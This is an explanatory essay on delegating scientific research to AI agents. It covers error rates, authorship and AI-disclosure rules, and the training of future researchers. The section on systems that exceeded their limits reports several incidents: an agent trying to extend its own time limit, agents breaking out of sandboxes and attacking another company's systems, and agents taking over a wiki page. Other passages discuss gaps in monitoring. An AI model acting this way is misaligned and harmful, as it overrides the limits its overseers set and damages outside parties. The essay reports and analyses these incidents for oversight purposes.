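A delegated researcher has to be more reliable, or at least leave better records, because the person who receives the finished study may never look at most of the steps. How reliable it must be depends on the field. In mathematics a proof assistant can catch nearly every faulty step, so an agent that often fails can still be worth using. An error in machine learning may waste a few training runs. In medicine an error could harm patients, and reviewers who catch 30% of errors would be far from adequate as the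 only safeguard.

An independent researcher also builds new projects on its own earlier results. If each result has an 85% chance of being sound, a chain of five has only a 44% chance of being sound throughout. At 99% per result, the chance is 95%. An agent that keeps its conclusions despite contrary evidence would be especially risky here, because it wouldn't use later results to correct an early mistake.

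An AI agent that chooses research questions can reject a promising one. Reviewers can't catch this error by reading papers, because the agent writes no paper on a question it rejects. A laboratory could have scientists look at a random sample of the rejected questions, though it might take years of further research to find out which rejections were mistakes.

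## Who directs and answers for research done by AI systems

Scientists oversee an agent's choice of what to study when they review the questions it rejected. Someone also has to limit what the system may do while it works, and someone has to answer for the published result. Delegating research to an agent separates these jobs, whereas one person using a task assistant usually does them all without thinking about it. In the Parkinson's example, a researcher picks the question, runs the code herself and signs the paper.

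| | Task assistant | Delegated researcher | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | A person | A person sets the main question, and the system chooses the steps | The system, within a field and a budget that people set |
| Limiting what the system may do | A person approves each step | People set permissions in advance, and software or hardware enforces them | The same, but over months or years of work that people must be able to stop |
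| Answering for the result | The person who checked each step | The person who delegated the work and may not have seen most of it | A person or institution, though journals wrote their rules with other cases in mind |

### Rules on authorship and disclosure

An author gets credit for a paper and has to answer questions about it. *AI时代，我们需要什么样的学术规范* (Cui, Chen and Wang, 2026) collects accounts from five Chinese researchers. One of them, Liu Xiaoming of Xi'an Jiaotong University, was reviewing a paper on city traffic and thought its curves looked too smooth, since real traffic data contain sensor errors and road closures. He asked what the original sampling rate was and how the authors had handled missing values, but got no direct answer. Liu says researchers now often use AI to clean and complete real data until the data no longer reflect what happened. A journal can reject such a paper and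 a university can investigate its author, but neither can hold a language model to account.

Journals and preprint servers don't accept AI systems as authors, according to Prothom Alo's *এআইয়ের সহায়তায় লেখা গবেষণাপত্রের মালিক কে*, which draws on a report in *Science*. The guidelines of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) require an author to take responsibility for planning the research, analysing the data and checking the text. In January 2026, the ICMJE expanded its guidance on AI into a separate section covering authors, reviewers and editors (ICMJE, 2026). Ukraine's digital ministry issued recommendations in the autumn that also rule out AI authors and, according to UA.News' *Ukraine has developed guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in science*, forbid using algorithms to decide who gets research funding.

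Disclosure rules also became stricter in 2026. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require authors to state in every paper which AI tools they used and for what. The editors promise no "penalty" for using AI, but authors must verify whatever it produced (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, 2026). Oxford University Press updated its guidelines in September after research found that many authors were unsure when to disclose AI use (Research Information, *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors*, 2026). Véronique Kiermer, chief scientific officer of the publisher PLOS, supports disclosure but thinks it becomes meaningless if authors have to declare every spelling correction.

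In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) urges mathematics journals and conferences to require detailed statements of how AI was used. His essay opens with one, which names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists its tasks, including finding historical examples, searching for legal precedents and helping with the bibliography. Readers can tell from these details which claims to double-check, but not from a bare statement that the author "used AI".

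Few authors disclose that they used AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two studies of submissions to the JAMA Network and BMJ journals, in which between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors reported using AI. In Elsevier's survey, about 58% of researchers said they used it. Some of those researchers never used it on a manuscript, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

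Authors have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite thirteen experiments in which people placed less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who said nothing. Editors can't reliably detect undisclosed use, because detection software misses reworded text. It also wrongly flags people writing in a second language more often than others. Disclosure rules therefore depend on authors' honesty, and they currently put honest authors at a disadvantage.

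Rules for peer reviewers are often stricter. Jackson and colleagues ban reviewers from using AI, partly because manuscripts are confidential and a company might train its models on what reviewers upload. They mention the disputes over Claude's enzyme discovery and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, in which researchers suspected that their own work had reached a model, though both companies deny it. A model on the reviewer's own computer would reduce this risk, but the journal cannot verify that a reviewer used one.

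One large conference tested a ban on language models in peer review by randomly assigning papers to reviewers who could use them or to reviewers who could not. The two groups of papers received nearly the same scores and decisions. This suggests AI did not distort the verdicts much, but the test did not address confidentiality, and some reviewers may have ignored the ban. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* notes that reviewers increasingly use AI even where journals forbid it.

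### When nobody can read everything

All these rules assume that a person has checked the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that this assumption fails once a researcher can produce more than they can read. They cite an estimate that a machine can write a whole conference submission for about two dollars, while each submission needs two or three reviewers and several hours of an expert's time. If the rules still require a human signature, busy people will sign work they haven't read, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether they read it.

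OpenAI avoided the problem in October by naming its model as the sole author of its mathematical manuscripts. The company claims no academic credit and has asked scientists to help review and understand the manuscripts, but several mathematicians told *Science* that they could not follow many of the proofs.

The bioethicist David Resnik says that nobody can take moral responsibility for something they don't understand, and that papers of this kind should not be published. Brian Earp, a bioethicist at the National University of Singapore, would let at least one person act as a "certifying author", who verifies the final result and vouches for it.

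OpenAI's manuscripts show how far apart these positions are. Many include Lean proofs, but Resnik's standard would hold back any proof that nobody understands, even if Lean had accepted every step. Under Earp's proposal, a certifying author could confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim and that the checks had run. In a drug study, though, no program can check every step, so a certifying author would still have to understand the patients, the data and the comparison. The proposal therefore saves the most work in mathematics, which already has the best checks.

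Another answer is to publish less. *The artificial intelligence revolution*, an essay in a scientific journal, argues that language models will amplify the worst incentives in academia, and that only a change in academic culture could prevent a flood of weaker papers. A scientist who publishes only what she has checked can honestly answer for all of it. But if her rivals don't do the same, she will have fewer papers than they do when she applies for a job. Gusev and Bernal Neira therefore want hiring committees to stop counting papers. They object to holding back sound results, however, because others could check or use them.

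They propose instead to grade each claim by how thoroughly it has been checked. A claim could be machine-checked, reviewed by agents, audited by sampling or reviewed by a person. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that agents had accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models changed.

Sampling works well when a moderate error rate is tolerable. If experts check 100 claims and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. In the earlier example of a $1 million trial, delegation would be worthwhile if fewer than one claim in 500 were flawed. To show that with the same confidence, experts would have to check about 1,500 claims and find no flaws. They would also have to spot every flaw, and human reviewers miss most of them.

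Gusev and Bernal Neira also suggest replacing many papers with short, machine-readable records. Each would state the claim and its assumptions, link to a proof or to code that others can rerun, and include the search for earlier work. Audit agents already find altered claims far more reliably when they have such records. Records also make it easier for a person to take responsibility for a study, but a hospital that relies on the study still needs someone who will answer for the consequences.

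### Systems that exceeded their limits

The person who answers for a result may also have to answer for what the system did along the way. In an early, minor case, Sakana's researchers reported that when some experiments ran over their time limit, the first version of the AI Scientist tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their makers. Some of the systems broke the limits set for them, and at least one got round human oversight in physical tasks. The collection can't show how common this is, because its editors picked the cases for being striking. They also point out that the same tendency to find unexpected solutions leads to real discoveries, so it is hard to remove without making the systems less useful.

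In a much more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke out of their isolated environments and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Their task was in cybersecurity, not science, but Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that the agents sustained coordinated work for days without human direction, which a long research project also requires.

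OpenAI shut down the service in which it trains its agents, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also expanded its monitoring and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety work.

In August, OpenAI found that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and confined it to more secure environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week. The restrictions slowed some research, but researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore do little to slow a company's research overall, although it can still make the most dangerous part safer.

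In September, Fortune reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it. Later that month, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. On 28 September, the company called in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for a new requirement that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is still working towards this goal.

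OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had been reviewing its agents' past activity for months, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every task in which a model acts as an agent at the company.

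Outsiders have not yet established how well the new controls work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, citing at least 80 incidents. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its testing procedures. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says every large developer faces such risks.

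OpenAI signed agreements on the same day with four outside assessors, who will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had pledged. One assessor, Apollo Research, has a team of six for four months, and its two reports are therefore unlikely to appear before spring 2027. In early December 2026, OpenAI was thus training its most capable models under stricter controls that it had largely assessed itself.

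### Laboratory equipment and hazardous subjects

The AI Scientist's attempt to extend its time limit would have wasted some computing time at worst. A similar attempt by an agent that controls a furnace or a chemical reactor could injure someone. Laboratories can reduce this risk by putting the important limits where the agent's software can't change them, such as in a heater that cuts out at a fixed temperature or a chemical store that only people can unlock. They also need a safe way to interrupt the work, because a chemical reaction, unlike a training run, may be more dangerous if it is stopped halfway than if it finishes.

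People checked every plan in the Chalmers yeast experiments, which was practical with only eight hypotheses. Checking every plan is less practical when a delegated AI researcher revises its plan after each of several hundred results. A laboratory could approve a range of harmless experiments in advance and require the system to get permission for any others. The system would then be free to work within a narrow area, much as a new doctoral student is.

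Some research is hazardous even when its results are correct, because they could help someone do harm. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a drug-discovery model whose operators set it to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed tens of thousands of candidates. Reviewers ask whether a result is correct, new and useful, but if agents both run and review the research, nobody will ask whether the result should be produced at all unless people add that step.

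Gusev and Bernal Neira would place safeguards where people can still enforce them. Developers can refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse, laboratories and suppliers can control access to materials and equipment, and regulators can refuse to rely on results that nobody understands. These measures are not secure, since anyone running an open-weight model can remove its built-in safeguards. Still, a country or company could reasonably keep AI as a task assistant in parts of biology long after it becomes capable of more.

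### Who will be able to judge results in twenty years

Every form of oversight needs people who can recognise bad work. Researchers have usually learned to do this by working on small parts of someone else's project, such as cleaning data or running a routine analysis, under a supervisor who pointed out their mistakes. AI agents now do many of these tasks. A group with a fixed budget may get more results by spending a student's salary on computing. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that if every group in a field does this, the field will have no experienced researchers a generation later.

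The evidence that this has started is indirect. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a November 2025 study of the jobs most exposed to language models. It found that employment fell by about 16% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25, while it grew by more than 8% among those aged 35 to 49. Another study, of 62 million workers, found that firms adopting generative AI hired fewer junior staff but continued to add senior staff. Neither study is about researchers, and other changes in the economy may have contributed to these results.

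A shortage of senior scientists would also take a long time to show. Suppose a field has 300 senior scientists who each spend ten years in training and thirty in senior posts, so that ten retire and ten replace them each year. If the field halves its intake of students in 2026, it will still have 300 senior scientists in 2036, because earlier students will keep finishing until then, and 250 in 2046. Even with no new students, it would have 200 in 2046. The loss becomes severe only after that, and repairing it would take at least another decade.

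The more immediate danger is that people will complete their training without learning to judge results. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an experiment in which unrestricted access to a language model improved students' performance on exercises but left them worse off once they lost access. A version that gave hints instead of answers prevented this harm, though its users did no better on their own than students who had never had a model. Classroom exercises are very different from doctoral research, but a similar effect is plausible there, because a student who has never spent a week tracking down a false result may not suspect one later.

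The same evidence gives some reason for hope, because how students used the model made a difference. Go players' moves also became better and more original after programs surpassed them, so people can learn from a stronger machine if they keep playing. Research groups could have students attempt an analysis before seeing the agent's version, or give them finished studies with planted errors to find. Examiners could ask candidates to defend a result in person, since a thesis no longer proves that its author understands it.

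Gusev and Bernal Neira want universities and governments to fund training as a shared long-term asset, like a laboratory building, so that it isn't judged against computing by the number of results it produces. They also think fields should stop spending years on skills that, like long multiplication, people need to understand but no longer need to do fast. But they admit that practising a skill may be how people come to understand it. They know of no tested way to give someone an experienced researcher's judgement without the years of work that used to build it.

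### Whether people should keep choosing the questions

Some people think humans should keep choosing the research questions however capable AI becomes. Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* argues that people's values and practical needs determine which questions matter and how much certainty is enough. On this view, an agent that chose which cancer to study would be deciding whose illness matters most, and scientific skill would not give it the authority to do that. A more practical worry is that if a few companies' agents choose the problems, those companies effectively set the agenda for whole fields. LaBRI's *The Industrialization of Research* lists control of questions among its main concerns, along with the risk that the systems producing results share the same biases as the systems checking them.

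Others think close supervision keeps agents from doing much of what they can. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's own experiment, the people were the slowest part of the process and supplied no scientific ideas, yet the agents produced 45 potential papers. Anthropic's alignment agents did no better when they started from human ideas than when they chose their own direction. A scientist who insists on approving every question may therefore delay useful results, which would hurt people waiting for a treatment. Gusev and Bernal Neira remark that if agents cured cancer after someone typed a single sentence, few people outside research would ask who had typed it.

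The two sides disagree partly about whether choosing a question is a skill or a right. The Transmitter's essay treats it mainly as a skill, and predicts that people will steer research only until AI is better at knowing which questions humans want answered. Someone who sees it as a right would not give it up even then, just as a patient may want the final say over treatment even though the doctor knows far more.

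Much of the disagreement disappears when people and agents divide the choice of what to study. A government can decide to spend more on dementia than on baldness, and a laboratory head can set a budget and rule out certain experiments, while agents choose among the thousands of smaller questions that follow. Gusev and Bernal Neira favour a similar division. They would have agents work across whole fields such as pure mathematics, where a correct result does little harm, and keep people closely involved where mistakes or misuse could be serious. This works only while the people in charge understand enough of the smaller questions to notice when the agents' choices no longer match what they wanted.
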